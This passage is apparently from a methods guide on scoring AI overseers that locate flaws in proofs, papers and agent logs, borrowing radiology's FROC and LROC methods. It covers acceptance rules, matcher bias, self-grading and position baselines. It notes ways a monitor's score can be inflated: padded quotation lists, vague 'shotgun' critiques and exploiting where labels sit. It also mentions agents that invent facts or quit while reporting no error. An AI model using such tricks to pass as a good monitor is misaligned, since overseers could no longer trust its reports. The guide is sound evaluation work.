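| First error | Reads up to the first error | It may be a trivial slip |
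| Fatal error | Reads everything and judges severity | A correct report of a lesser error has nothing to match |
| Every error | Reads everything and lists all errors | It is expensive and rarely complete |

If the overseer may report any number of flaws, the answer key should list every error. Otherwise, correct reports of less serious errors will count as false marks. If the key also gives the severity of each error, a tester can derive the other two labels from it.

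### Clean items and their flawed twins

The set also needs clean items, to expose an overseer that flags everything. Ideally, each one is the same work as a flawed item, but without the flaw. If the clean and flawed items come from different sources, an overseer may be able to tell them apart by something other than the flaw.

The programming dataset in *FindTheFlaws* shows how this can happen. Half of its 650 original problems came with a correct program written by a person. The other half came with a program in which GPT-4 had inserted a bug that it then failed to notice. The flawed programs were therefore written for different, perhaps harder, problems, and a model had edited them. Using the same problems for both groups would have removed the difference in problems, though the edits could still have left a trace.

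An output with a natural flaw has no correct original, but someone can create a matching correct version by repairing the flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* had models revise faulty proofs using experts' suggested corrections, then had other strong models check the results. This produced about 1,200 additional valid proofs for training a verifier. For a test set, an expert should check each repair, since models often accept invalid proofs.

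No one can be certain that an item is clean, because the label means only that qualified people looked for flaws and found none. How hard they looked varies. For 191 science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, experts revised or rewrote 45 of the correct solutions, were confident that 143 had no problems, and said of the other three only that rewriting them in steps had added no new errors.

The original designs in *Tampered ML* have to meet a lower standard, since each only needs to be sounder than its edited version. That is enough when a model chooses between the two, but not for counting false marks, because a critic that reads an original by itself may report a real weakness in it.

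Finished research papers can also contain flaws. The system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* examined 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions held after revision. A tester who had used these preprints as clean items would have counted each of those findings as a false mark.

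### Real flaws missing from the key

The same problem affects flawed items. In SPOT, an author's note may leave out some of the results that an error affects, as well as smaller errors in the same paper. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* therefore recommends that experts review the errors that models report. The experts need to read the model's reason as well as the location, because a model can name the right theorem but give an irrelevant objection.

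Radiologists use a truth panel to set the reference standard. This is a group of experts, separate from the readers under test, who decide where the lesions are. They often have information that the readers lack, such as biopsy results or later scans.

The Lung Image Database Consortium had four radiologists read each of its 1,018 chest CT scans. Each radiologist first marked the scan alone, then saw the other three's anonymized marks and made a final decision, with no requirement to agree. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four marked only 928 that way. The number of flaws in an answer key can therefore depend heavily on how many reviewers must mark a flaw for it to count.

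A panel can review an AI overseer's unmatched marks in much the same way. Two experts judge each mark independently, and a third settles any disagreement, as a computer science lecturer did for 32 disputed programs in *FindTheFlaws*. If the panel still can't decide, the tester can label the mark ambiguous and leave it out of the score, as with the CELS sentences.

The panel should not know which overseer made a mark. Partway through the medical labelling, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. The clinician who had answered every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%, and agreed with the official answers more often. The other clinicians, who had split the questions between them, showed no significant change. The hint was true and seems to have helped, but a misleading one could make a panel's judgments less accurate.

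When the panel confirms a new flaw, the tester adds it to the key and rescores every overseer. Suppose the key lists 50 flaws and two overseers each find 40 (80%). The first also makes 60 unmatched marks, and the panel confirms that 15 of them are real flaws. The first overseer has now found 55 of 65 flaws (85%), and its false marks drop from 60 to 45. If the second overseer reported none of the 15, its share falls to 62%. But it may have found other unlisted flaws, so the comparison is fair only if the panel reviews both overseers' unmatched marks.

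## Defining what counts as finding the flaw

The tester compares the overseer's report with the answer key using an acceptance rule, which sets how close a mark must be to a known flaw to count as a hit. The matcher, which may be a person, a program or a language model, applies the rule. The score for the same answers can change from good to bad depending on the rule.

### The acceptance radius

The simplest rule for an X-ray counts a mark as a hit if it is close enough to the lesion's centre, and as a false mark otherwise. *The FROC paradigm* gives the example of a round lesion 10 mm across. Two coins of that size that lie side by side and just touch have centres 10 mm apart, so the limit is set at 10 mm. The circle that accepts marks has four times the area of the lesion, so a mark can miss the lesion and still count as a hit.

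This leeway is deliberate, because a radiologist and the surgeon who removes the lesion can treat it properly without agreeing on its exact centre. How close a mark must be depends on the clinical task, so *The FROC paradigm* advises against a rigid rule. For doubtful marks, the tester should ask a radiologist who isn't a reader in the study.

Another tester could as reasonably choose 5 mm or 15 mm. *Spatial Localization Accuracy of Radiologists in Free-Response Studies* (2007) calls the choice of radius arbitrary and says it makes results hard to compare across studies. The paper tries to avoid using a radius by classifying marks according to what the reader saw. A mark is a "perceptual hit" if the reader made it on seeing the lesion, and a "perceptual miss" if the reader was looking at something else that resembled a lesion. A three-parameter statistical model describes how far each kind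 of mark tends to fall from the lesion's centre and estimates how many of each kind there were.

On a small set of mammograms, the estimates ranked specialists above residents, as they should. But the method gives only likely totals, so a tester can't use it to determine whether a particular mark came from seeing the lesion. A critic's explanation of its objection is more direct evidence of what it noticed.

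### Step numbers and named places

In a proof or an agent log, the nearest equivalent to a point on a film is a step number. The overseer lists the steps it considers wrong. A listed step is a hit if the answer key also marks it wrong, and a false mark otherwise. A simple program can do the matching. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* on 200 proofs with every step labeled right or wrong.

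A rule that requires the exact step scores a near miss the same as a wild guess, and which step is correct can depend on the definition. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects logs of 220 failed agent runs and defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4 and a verifier fails to catch it at step 6. The run could still have recovered until step 6, so that is the correct answer under this definition. A monitor that names step 4 is marked wrong, even though it found where the false fact came from.

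Experts also agreed less on the step than on the agent responsible. Their first-round Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent. A model that could search the full logs named the right agent in 65.9% of cases but the right step in only 30.3%.

A tolerance window accepts any step within a fixed distance of the correct one. A window of two steps on either side would accept step 4 in this example. But neighbouring steps aren't always related. Step 6 of a proof may rest on step 2 and have nothing to do with step 5. The window also makes lucky hits more likely, especially when the flaw is in the middle of the proof. In a twelve-step proof, it accepts five steps if the flaw is in the middle but only three if it is in step 1. A tester can avoid both problems by listing in the key, before the test, every step where a competent reader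 could reasonably place the flaw.

Research papers are rarely divided into numbered steps, so Barkallah and colleagues located errors by named parts of the paper, such as "Lemma 4.1", in 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected an error. They used a language model to match the names. But a lemma's proof can be long, and the author's correction note may give little detail about the error. One note reads only "Minor corrections to Theorem 1.5 and Lemma 2.1". A critic that invents an error in Lemma 2.1 would be credited with finding the flaw, because the answer key doesn't describe the actual error.

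### Overlap of quoted text: FLAWS

An overseer can also quote the passage it objects to. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests this with machine-learning conference papers. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5, listed each paper's main claims and planted errors that undermined them. If a model could find an error it had planted, the researchers discarded that error, which left 713 altered papers. A model then picked out other passages that the edit had made wrong, so the answer key for one error can contain several excerpts.

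The overseer reads the paper as a PDF and quotes up to ten passages, with the most serious first. No quotation may be longer than the longest excerpt in the key. Without these limits, an overseer could quote the whole paper and always get credit for finding the flaw.

A program then counts the fewest words it must insert, delete or replace to turn the quotation into the key excerpt:

similarity = 1 − (word edits needed) / (words in the longer passage)

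If both passages have 30 words and 6 of them differ, the similarity is 0.8. A similarity above 0.5 counts as a match. The program also compares runs of whole sentences within each passage, so quoting an extra sentence doesn't prevent a match. A language model separately judges whether the two passages come from the same place, and a match by either method counts as a hit.

Xi and colleagues decided against comparing passages by meaning alone, because a paper often makes the same point in several places. This table shows how often each overseer quoted the planted error:

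| Overseer | In its first quotation (%) | In its first three (%) | In up to ten (%) | Median number of quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 4 |

All five are 2025 models, so the table is more useful for understanding the rule than for judging current overseers. DeepSeek and Grok are level after three quotations, but DeepSeek, which typically made about twice as many quotations as Grok, is 12 points ahead after ten. As with the SPOT score, false marks are not penalized, so an overseer gains by filling its list.

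The score also doesn't depend on the reason a critic gives for objecting to a sentence. One of the papers is about reviewers who collude to be assigned each other's papers. In the original, a reviewer's bid on a paper doubled the score used to assign it, but in the altered version the bid only added 0.1. The answer key contains this formula. It also contains the sentences reporting how well the colluders did, because the edit undermines those results. A critic could quote one of these sentences, complain that the dataset is too small, and get credit for finding the error.

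### Comparing the reason with a description

Scoring an overseer's reason for flagging an output requires an answer key that describes what is wrong. Barkallah and colleagues used expert referees' reports to build such a key for 16 research-level proofs. It lists 24 errors, each with an exact quotation and a description, and GPT 5.5 decides which errors, if any, each objection matches.

For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian and colleagues used a matcher that gave each rationale one of four grades, and only the top grade counted as a pass. The table applies these grades to the twelve-step proof, where the flawed element is the division in step 7. Suppose that step starts from (a − b)x = (a − b)y and divides by a − b to get x = y, even though a − b may be zero.

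| Grade | What the overseer did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Found the element and gave the right reason | Step 7 divides by a − b, which is zero if a = b |
| Same element, different reason | Found the element but gave a wrong, vague or conditional reason | Step 7 divides by a − b, which may be negative |
| Valid but different | Found a real flaw other than the planted one | Step 11 skips a case, and the key doesn't list this |
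| Not found | Found no real flaw | Step 3 needs positive numbers, which step 2 has already established |

If a rationale could fit either of the top two grades, the matcher must choose the lower one. None of the 8,781 rationales in the audit received "valid but different", probably because the two designs in a pair differed only in the planted flaw. A critic that reads a single item rather than a pair is more likely to give a rationale that fits that grade.

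### Evidence that someone can check

A critique can also count as a hit if it proves that the flaw exists. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask critics for a "witness", such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction, that a judge can check without verifying the whole answer. The judge then upholds the objection, rejects it or marks it unresolved. For step 7, one witness is a = b = 1, x = 2 and y = 3, which makes both sides of the equation 0 even though x and y are different.

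In their experiment, eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions and criticised one another's answers. A panel of models judged each objection, and when the panel disagreed, a person decided. When the researchers replaced the human judges with a single model, even one as weak as GPT-3.5, the ranking of the eight models barely changed (rank correlations of 0.98 to 1).

This rule needs no answer key to confirm that a critic found a flaw, but it can't count the flaws that critics miss. If no critic produces a witness, the answer may still have a flaw that no one has found. Even when a critic does produce one, such as a failing test, it can show that a program is wrong without showing which line causes the error.

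Some flaws have no counterexample. The circle proof, for instance, reaches a true conclusion but never shows that a minimum exists. Marro and colleagues let critics object that an important step is missing or unexplained. The judge then has to decide how much explanation the proof needs, which is less clear-cut than checking a sum.

### One critique under six rules

Suppose a critic says that step 8 is wrong because it uses x = y. The critic quotes the line from step 7 that divides by a − b and says the division is valid only if a − b is positive. It offers a − b = −1 as a counterexample.

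| Acceptance rule | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exact step number | False mark | It names step 8 |
| Step number, give or take one | Hit | Step 8 is next to step 7 |
| Overlap of quoted text | Hit | The quotation comes from step 7 |
| Same element, any reason | Hit | It identifies the division |
| Same element, right reason | False mark | Dividing by a negative number is fine here |
| Counterexample that checks out | False mark | If −x = −y, then x = y |

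Whether this critique should count as a hit depends on who will use it. It would lead a writer to the right line, but someone who tried the counterexample might dismiss the critique. The tester should choose the scoring rule with that user in mind, much as radiologists do when they choose the radius.

### Duplicate, vague and hedged marks

Detection programs often mark the same lesion more than once, though radiologists rarely do. The programs' designers usually merge marks that lie close together and keep the highest rating. Testers should merge an overseer's duplicate objections in the same way, especially if they run the overseer several times and combine the reports, as Barkallah and colleagues did. Two objections to the division in step 7 should count as one hit, and two copies of the same false objection to step 3 as one false mark.

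Merging duplicate marks before looking at the answer key is safest, because the key then can't influence which marks count as the same. Merging by location alone can combine a right and a wrong objection to the same step, so if the reason counts towards the score, the tester should merge only marks that make the same claim.

One vague mark can cover several flaws. If a critic says that steps 5 to 9 of the circle proof lack rigour, a generous matcher might credit it with finding both the mixed-up signs in step 5 and the fatal gap in step 9. A simple safeguard is to count each mark towards only one flaw, unless the critic explains what is wrong in each place. The *Tampered ML* matcher is also not allowed to combine separate remarks into an exact match. A critic that mentions the division in one sentence and raises a concern about zeros elsewhere doesn't get an exact match, because it hasn't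 connected the two.

Long lists of claims cause a similar problem. Marro and colleagues let judges reject a "shotgun" critique that makes too many claims, although no critic in their experiment wrote one.

A critic may also hedge by saying that the division "could be an issue". Ebadian and colleagues don't accept a conditional concern as an exact match. If the overseer rates each flaw it marks, the tester can instead tell it to state the flaw plainly and express any doubt in the rating. Weak suspicions then stay in the data, and whether they count depends on the rating threshold.

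### When the matcher is wrong

Any matcher that uses judgment makes mistakes. To measure them, the tester has two experts decide which answers in a sample are hits, without seeing the matcher's decisions or the overseers' names. How often the experts agree with each other is also worth reporting, because a matcher can't be expected to settle cases they disagree on.

The matcher in *AdvancedMathBench* agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether the matcher errs by accepting bad explanations or rejecting good ones. Agreement can also be high simply because most answers are misses. Xi and colleagues checked their matcher on 253 answers where two people agreed, and 190 of these were misses, so a matcher that rejected everything would have agreed with people 75% of the time.

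The real matcher did much better, accepting 6 of the 190 misses and rejecting 1 of the 63 hits. But this check left out 32 answers on which the two people disagreed, which are likely the hardest to match. In an earlier trial on 190 answers, the same combined rule counted about 56 hits, while manual inspection found 42.

The language model did worse on its own in that trial, though its total looked better. It counted about 41 hits, almost the same as the manual total, but only about 26 were real. The rest were false acceptances that happened to offset the hits it missed. Testers should therefore compare decisions answer by answer.

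A tester who knows the two error rates can correct the score. Let *f* be the share of misses that the matcher accepts and *r* the share of hits that it rejects. Then

true hit rate = (measured hit rate − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *r*)

With the rates from the later check, *f* = 0.03 and *r* = 0.02, GPT 5's score falls from 39% to 38% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 20% to 17%. With the rates from the earlier trial, about 0.12 and 0.10, GPT 5 falls to 34% and Gemini to 10%. False acceptances inflate a weak overseer's score more because it has more misses that the matcher can accept by mistake.

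The correction assumes that the matcher is equally lenient to every overseer, and it may not be. Suppose two critics each review 100 flawed proofs. The precise critic names the flaw in 60 and makes a specific false claim about the other 40. The vague critic names the flaw in 40 and says of the other 60 that "the middle of the argument needs more justification". A strict matcher scores them 60 and 40. A lenient matcher that accepts half of the vague remarks scores them 60 and 70. The tester should measure the matcher's error rates separately for each overseer.

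Real matchers differ in leniency as well. Ebadian and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 regrade 160 rationales, 80 that Opus 4.7 had graded exact and 80 that it had not. Gemini upgraded 23 rationales to exact and downgraded 1, while GPT-5.2 upgraded 4 and downgraded 7. If both groups are representative, the overall share of exact rationales would be about 89% with Gemini as the matcher and 79% with GPT-5.2, compared with the published 85.5%.

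Most models would still have the right reason most of the time, but a ten-point spread is enough to change a close ranking. The same matcher should therefore score every overseer in a comparison, and preferably it shouldn't be one of the overseers being compared. Opus 4.7 graded its own rationales as well as the other models' and scored highest, at 92.6%. It may have deserved the top score, but an outside matcher would have removed the doubt that self-grading creates.

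A simple matcher may work as well as a more elaborate one, or better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of using language models to grade open-ended work, such as essays and biology answers. A single rubric did better than more complicated methods, including one that split the grading into separate criteria. Matching critiques to flaws is a different task, so this result is only a reason to try a simple matcher first and check it against experts.

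### Reporting a strict and a loose score

No single rule suits every use, so a tester can report both a strict and a loose score. For written critiques, the strict score might require the right element and the right reason, while the loose score accepts the right element with any reason. In the *Tampered ML* audit, all 19 models scored between 99% and 100% under the loose rule, so their scores barely differed. Under the strict rule, they scored between 73.5% and 92.6%.

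The choice of rule also affects how large an improvement looks. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from the logs, accuracy in naming the agent fell from 66% to 54%, while accuracy in naming the exact step fell by almost half, from 30% to 17%. Someone who saw only the looser score would underestimate how much a monitor needs those records.

The tester should set both rules before seeing any results, and publish the marks that count under one but not the other. If one overseer leads under both rules, choosing between the overseers is easy. If each rule puts a different overseer ahead, as happened with the two invented critics, readers can use the disputed marks to see whether the loose rule is giving credit for useful near misses or for vague remarks.

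## Working out what guessing would score

Even a strict acceptance rule counts some lucky guesses as hits, so a location score means little until the tester knows what an overseer could score without reading the item.

Suppose a proof has twelve steps and one flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of them. An overseer that names one step at random is right 1/12 of the time, or 8.3%. If it names three different steps, the chance that one of them has the flaw is 3/12, or 25%. If the scoring rule also accepts a guess one step away from the flaw, a single guess at any step from 2 to 11 has the same 25% chance. Naming step 6, for example, counts as a hit when the flaw is in step 5, 6 or 7. Naming step 1 or step 12 scores only 16.7%.

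When items differ in length, the tester should work out the chance of a correct guess for each item and then average those chances. A random guess at the flawed step is right 50% of the time in a two-step run and 5% of the time in a twenty-step run, which averages 27.5%. Using the average length of eleven steps would give 9.1%, which is too low.

Researchers often use random guessing as their only baseline. *StepFinder* (2026), which introduces a method for finding the step that made a team of agents fail, uses a randomly chosen step as its lower bound. That bound is too low if flaws tend to occur in the same place.

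### When the last step is usually right

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured how well a monitor can score using only the position of steps in a run, in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They used failed runs from τ-bench, where an AI agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer. The final state of a database determines whether the agent succeeded. In many failures, the agent stops early, reports no error and ends with a polite message. The monitor has to name the decisive step, where failure became unavoidable.

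The researchers used a program to find the decisive step, which is the agent's first change after which the correct changes could no longer produce the target state. The program gets the target state by applying the correct changes to a fresh database. It then replays the agent's run and checks, after each change the agent made, whether the correct changes could still produce that state.

In the larger of the study's two main collections of runs, only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step that replay could verify. The share was 36.4% for airline runs and 2.3% for retail runs. In the other 530 failures, the agent left the job undone, but no single action made failure unavoidable. For these, the researchers label the point where the agent gave up, meaning the step where it handed the customer to a human or, if it never did, its last use of a tool. This convention puts the label at or near the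 end of the run.

A rule that always names the last step does very well on such labels, as the smaller collection shows:

| Agent and task | Failed runs | Random step (%) | Last step (%) | Activation monitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 39 | 14 | 67 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 34 | 50 | 88 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | 110 | 31 | 96 | 12 |

The activation monitor picks the step where the agent's internal activity differs most from that in successful runs. A random guess would score 50% in the second row, so the monitor's score there is less impressive than it looks. The guessing score is this high because 14 of those 34 runs have only one step, and any guess on them is right.

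GPT-4o, which read the runs, also did worse than the last-step rule on all three sets. In the 32 longer runs of the 70B agent, it chose one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the label only 6 times. It apparently interpreted the decisive step as the original cause, while the label marks the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers explained the convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B runs. Much of its low score had come from interpreting "decisive" differently, but it still scored below the last-step rule after the explanation.

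Guessing by position largely loses its advantage over guessing at random when the labels come from replay alone. On 38 failures with a verified step, the best position rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess. On average, the verified step came 42% of the way through the run. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the position rule is 29% to 61%, so position may still help a little, but far from enough to reach 96%.

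The share of failures with a verified step also varies widely between benchmarks. It was 87.4% for telecom runs on a newer version of τ-bench, but either 7.6% or 52.4% for a set of coding runs, depending on how the researchers defined recovery. A benchmark that labels one decisive step per run should report this share, since it shows how many labels mark something that happened rather than follow a convention.

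Run length gives a simple baseline for verdicts too. Failed runs in the larger collection tend to be longer, and counting steps alone separates them from successful runs with an AUC of 0.716. Mistral-Small-24B called 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence gave an AUC of 0.433, no better than chance. It had only the transcript, which does not show the final database. The activation monitor reached 0.787, so it beat the baseline here, unlike in the search for the decisive step.

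### Subtracting the best position rule

Naagarajan and Streif propose a correction that needs only the length of each run, the labelled step and the overseer's answer:

1. Score three rules that always name the first, middle or last step. Also calculate the score of a random guess, which is the average of 1/*n* over runs of *n* steps.
2. Split the runs at random into two halves. Find the best of the three position rules on one half and score it on the other. Repeat this for many splits and average the results.
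3. Subtract the position rule's accuracy from the overseer's. The difference is the positional lift.
4. Resample the runs to get an interval for the lift, and run a paired test of the overseer against the position rule. If there are several overseers or test sets, adjust for the number of tests.

Splitting the data matters because luck can inflate a rule's score when the rule is chosen and scored on the same runs. In seven of the study's test sets, this raised the position rule's score by 1.1 points on average and 4.6 at most. On a very small set, the chosen rule can score below a random guess, and the random score is then the better baseline.

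As an example, take 100 invented runs of twelve steps each, with a single split to keep the arithmetic short. On the first 50 runs, the first step is right 4 times, the middle step 5 times and the last step 20 times, so the tester chooses the last-step rule. The other 50 runs give these results:

| | Last-step rule right | Last-step rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor right | 11 | 14 |
| Monitor wrong | 7 | 18 |

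The monitor is right in 25 of 50 runs (50%) and the rule in 18 (36%), so the monitor's lift over the rule is 14 points. Compared with a random guess, the lift would have appeared to be 42 points.

The paired test uses the 21 runs where only one of the monitor and the rule was right. If the two were equally good, each of these runs would be equally likely to favour either, and a gap of seven or more wins would occur about 19% of the time. The monitor's 14 wins to the rule's 7 are therefore weak evidence of skill. The 95% interval for the lift runs from about −4 to 32 points. With ten times as many runs in the same proportions, it would narrow to between 8 and 20 points, and the monitor's advantage would be clear.

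### Which methods keep an advantage

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 126 failed runs from automatically generated teams of agents and 58 from hand-crafted teams. Its labels are not tied to the end of the run. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the generated runs, and always naming the last step is right in 12.1% of the hand-crafted ones.

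Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to ten published results on these runs, from the original benchmark and four later systems. They did not have each system's individual answers, so they worked from the reported accuracies and could not use the paired test.

| System | Runs | Right step (%) | Lift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Generated | 51.6 | 35.7 | 25 to 46 |
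| AgenTracer-8B, given the task's answer | Generated | 42.9 | 27.0 | 16 to 37 |
| CORRECT | Generated | 38.1 | 22.2 | 12 to 33 |
| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | Generated | 37.3 | 21.4 | 11 to 32 |
| Best original method | Generated | 25.4 | 9.5 | −1 to 19 |
| CHIEF | Hand-crafted | 29.3 | 17.2 | 2 to 31 |
| RAFFLES | Hand-crafted | 27.6 | 15.5 | 2 to 29 |
| AgenTracer-8B | Hand-crafted | 20.7 | 8.6 | −5 to 21 |
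| CORRECT | Hand-crafted | 17.2 | 5.1 | −7 to 17 |
| Best original method | Hand-crafted | 8.6 | −3.4 | −14 to 7 |

Six of the ten results still show an advantage. The four on generated runs look reliable, but the two on hand-crafted runs are less certain because their intervals start just above zero.

The result also depends on which position rules the tester tries. Always naming the second step scores 26.0% on the generated runs, slightly more than the best original method. The four leading results on these runs are still at least 11 points above this rule, though the researchers did not repeat their significance tests against it. SOAP, a newer method from *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), finds the right step in 47.6% of generated runs. That is about 22 points above the second-step rule, but this is only a rough comparison without an interval.

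The same paper shows how comparing a judge with random guessing can make it look better than it is. GPT-4o, given a whole hand-crafted run at once, named the right agent 59.8% of the time but the right step only 6.9% of the time. Its step score is higher than picking a step at random would get (4.2%) but lower than always picking the last step would get (12.1%).

None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agent logs showed a significant advantage after adjustment for the number of tests. Methods can still earn credit after the correction for guessing where position is little help in finding the flaw. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions labelled with the first wrong step, two language models beat the best position rule by 9 to 33 points on all four subsets. Six of these eight leads remained significant after the adjustment. Most of the models in the study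 are small or old by late-2026 standards, so these results are more informative about the tests than about what current overseers can do.

If a score also accepts steps near the correct one, as one of the scores that Chen and colleagues report does, the guessing baseline needs the same tolerance. On 143 long agent logs from another benchmark, TRAIL, GPT-4o never named the exact step but came within two steps of it 18% of the time. The logs average about 32 steps. In a 32-step log, if the correct step is at least two steps from either end, a random guess comes that close 5/32 of the time, or about 16%, so the 18% is little evidence of skill.

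A test set can also have a shortcut that guessing a fixed position would miss. In ALFAgent, where the errors are injected, no reasoning follows the faulty step. Choosing the last step that contains reasoning therefore finds the error 99.7% of the time, according to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026). CatchBench had a similar weakness because its list of tools always put the needed one first. Testers who plant flaws should look at how they built the data, write the simplest rule that might exploit it, and score that rule along with the others.

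### Lucky marks on X-rays

Radiologists face the same problem when a reader clicks on an image. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) showed 12 experienced readers mammograms for a quarter of a second or a full second. The readers said whether there was a mass and clicked where they had seen it. The researchers took the share of breast tissue covered by the mass as the chance of a lucky click, which averaged 4.4%. Accepting clicks within a margin around the mass raised the average to 9.1%.

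When readers saw dense breasts for a quarter of a second and correctly reported a mass, their accuracy in locating it rose from 10.8% to 20.4% with the wider margin. Their gain over chance also rose, from about 6 points to 11, so the wider margin was counting real near misses as well as lucky guesses.

Area gives only a rough estimate of how often a guess would hit, because lesions are more likely in some places than others, as Chakraborty's online textbook notes in *Chapter 25 Empirical plots*. People who do not know where a target is also tend to click near the centre of the image, much like a rule that always names the middle step. Carrigan and colleagues used images with masses in varied positions to limit this effect.

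Detection programs hit their targets by chance more often when they make many large marks. Li, Engelmann and colleagues (2007), in *True Detection versus “Accidental” Marking of Cancers by CAD on Chest Radiographs*, tested a program that drew circles 5 cm across on 34 chest X-rays, each with a cancer that a radiologist had missed. The program found 9 cancers (26%) if the centre of a circle had to fall inside the cancer, 14 (41%) if the whole cancer had to be inside a circle, and 18 (53%) if only part of it had to be. A circle drawn around a normal blood vessel could therefore count as a hit if a cancer lay at the circle's edge. In AuntMinnie's *Criteria determine CAD mark sensitivity*, Heber MacMahon, one of the researchers, points out that with almost six circles per X-ray, the chance of hitting a cancer is quite high.

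Another approach is to include luck in the statistical model. *Using incomplete and imprecise localization data on images* (Swensson, Maitz and colleagues, 1999) uses data from eight radiologists who placed suspected nodules in one of seven broad regions of a chest X-ray. A guess among seven equally likely regions would be right 14% of the time. The paper's method allows for locations correct by chance when it estimates the area under the ROC curve. In 28 of 29 datasets, its estimates had substantially smaller standard errors than those from ratings alone, so even a crude location was worth recording.

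A reader can also get the verdict right by luck. Carrigan and colleagues compare their readers with a hypothetical one who always knows where a mass is when they detect it. If this reader gives the right verdict but the wrong location, the verdict must have been a guess.

The same idea works for a critic. Suppose it rejects 60 of 100 flawed twelve-step proofs and 20 of 100 clean ones. Let *k* be the number of flaws it really finds, and assume that it rejects the remaining flawed proofs as often as clean ones. Then

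*k* + 0.2(100 − *k*) = 60, so *k* = 50

The other ten correct rejections are lucky. If the critic names a random step in each, it will hit the flaw in about one of them, leaving about nine correct rejections with the wrong location. If the tester finds 25 such rejections, luck probably doesn't explain them all. The critic may be detecting that something is wrong without locating it, or objecting to sound steps more often when a proof is flawed.

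### When position is real evidence

It is legitimate for a good overseer to use position. Someone who has read hundreds of agent logs knows where agents tend to fail, just as a radiologist knows where cancers tend to grow. The correction removes only the credit an overseer could get from position alone. An overseer that also uses the content of the run can still beat the rule, as long as the rule's score leaves enough room for improvement.

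The last-step rule is right 96% of the time on the retail runs, so a monitor's lift over it can be at most 4 points. A monitor that read every run and was right 90% of the time would have a lift of −6 points. Naagarajan and Streif therefore treat a positive lift as evidence that a method used more than position, but they do not treat a negative lift as evidence that it ignored the content.

How much credit an overseer should get for locating errors by their position depends on why the labelled errors tend to be at the last step. If agents in real use make most of their damaging errors there, always guessing the last step is useful and costs nothing, and a buyer needs to know how much better an overseer does. But on τ-bench the pattern comes mostly from the labelling convention, and knowing that the agent gave up at the end is little help to someone trying to fix it.

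A model can also point to where errors usually occur without recognizing one. The clinical models that Zhang and Beheshti tested often quoted the sentence most likely to contain an error, even when someone had corrected it.

A tester who plants flaws can spread them evenly over the steps, so that on average no position rule beats a random guess. But an overseer that has learned where real errors occur may then do worse in the test than in use. With natural flaws, the tester can keep the original positions and separately score the runs where the position rule fails. In the worked example, the monitor found 11 of the 18 flaws at the last step (61%) and 14 of the 32 elsewhere (44%), where always naming the last step would have found none.

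## Scoring an overseer that names one location

The share of flaws an overseer locates doesn't depend on how it treats clean work. A critic that names the right step in 80% of flawed proofs is of little use for screening proofs if it rates clean proofs as equally suspect. The ROC curve accounts for clean work but ignores location. The localization ROC (LROC) curve uses both the overseer's rating of each item and the one location it must name.

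Wunderlich and Noo (2012), in *A Nonparametric Procedure for Comparing the Areas Under Correlated LROC Curves*, credit the LROC curve to Starr and colleagues, who introduced it in 1975. Its horizontal axis, like the ROC curve's, is the share of clean items flagged. Its vertical axis is the share of flawed items that the overseer flags and for which it names the right location, so flagging a flawed item for the wrong location counts the same as missing it. Unlike the ROC curve, the LROC curve usually ends below the top right corner. When the threshold is so low that the overseer flags everything, the curve's height is the share of flawed items for which the named location is right.

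The area under the curve is again a probability for a random pair of one flawed and one clean item:

LROC area = P(flawed item located correctly and rated above the clean one)

Wunderlich and Noo prove this without assuming anything about how the reader searches. Ties again count as half, but only if the location is right.

### Two critics with the same ratings

Suppose critics A and B review the same eight proofs, four clean and four flawed, and happen to give identical ratings. Their ratings for three of the clean proofs are 20, 40 and 60. They find nothing suspicious in the fourth, which therefore ranks below every rated proof. The critics differ only in the steps they name in the flawed proofs:

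| Flawed proof | Rating | Clean proofs ranked lower | A names the right step | B names the right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 90 | 4 | Yes | No |
| F2 | 70 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| F3 | 50 | 3 | Yes | No |
| F4 | 30 | 2 | No | Yes |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a flawed and a clean proof. The flawed proof has the higher rating in 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of them, so both critics have an ROC area of 13/16, or 0.81. The LROC area counts these pairs only if the critic also named the right step in the flawed proof. A gets 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 pairs, for an area of 11/16, or 0.69. B gets 4 + 2 = 6, for an area of 6/16, or 0.38.

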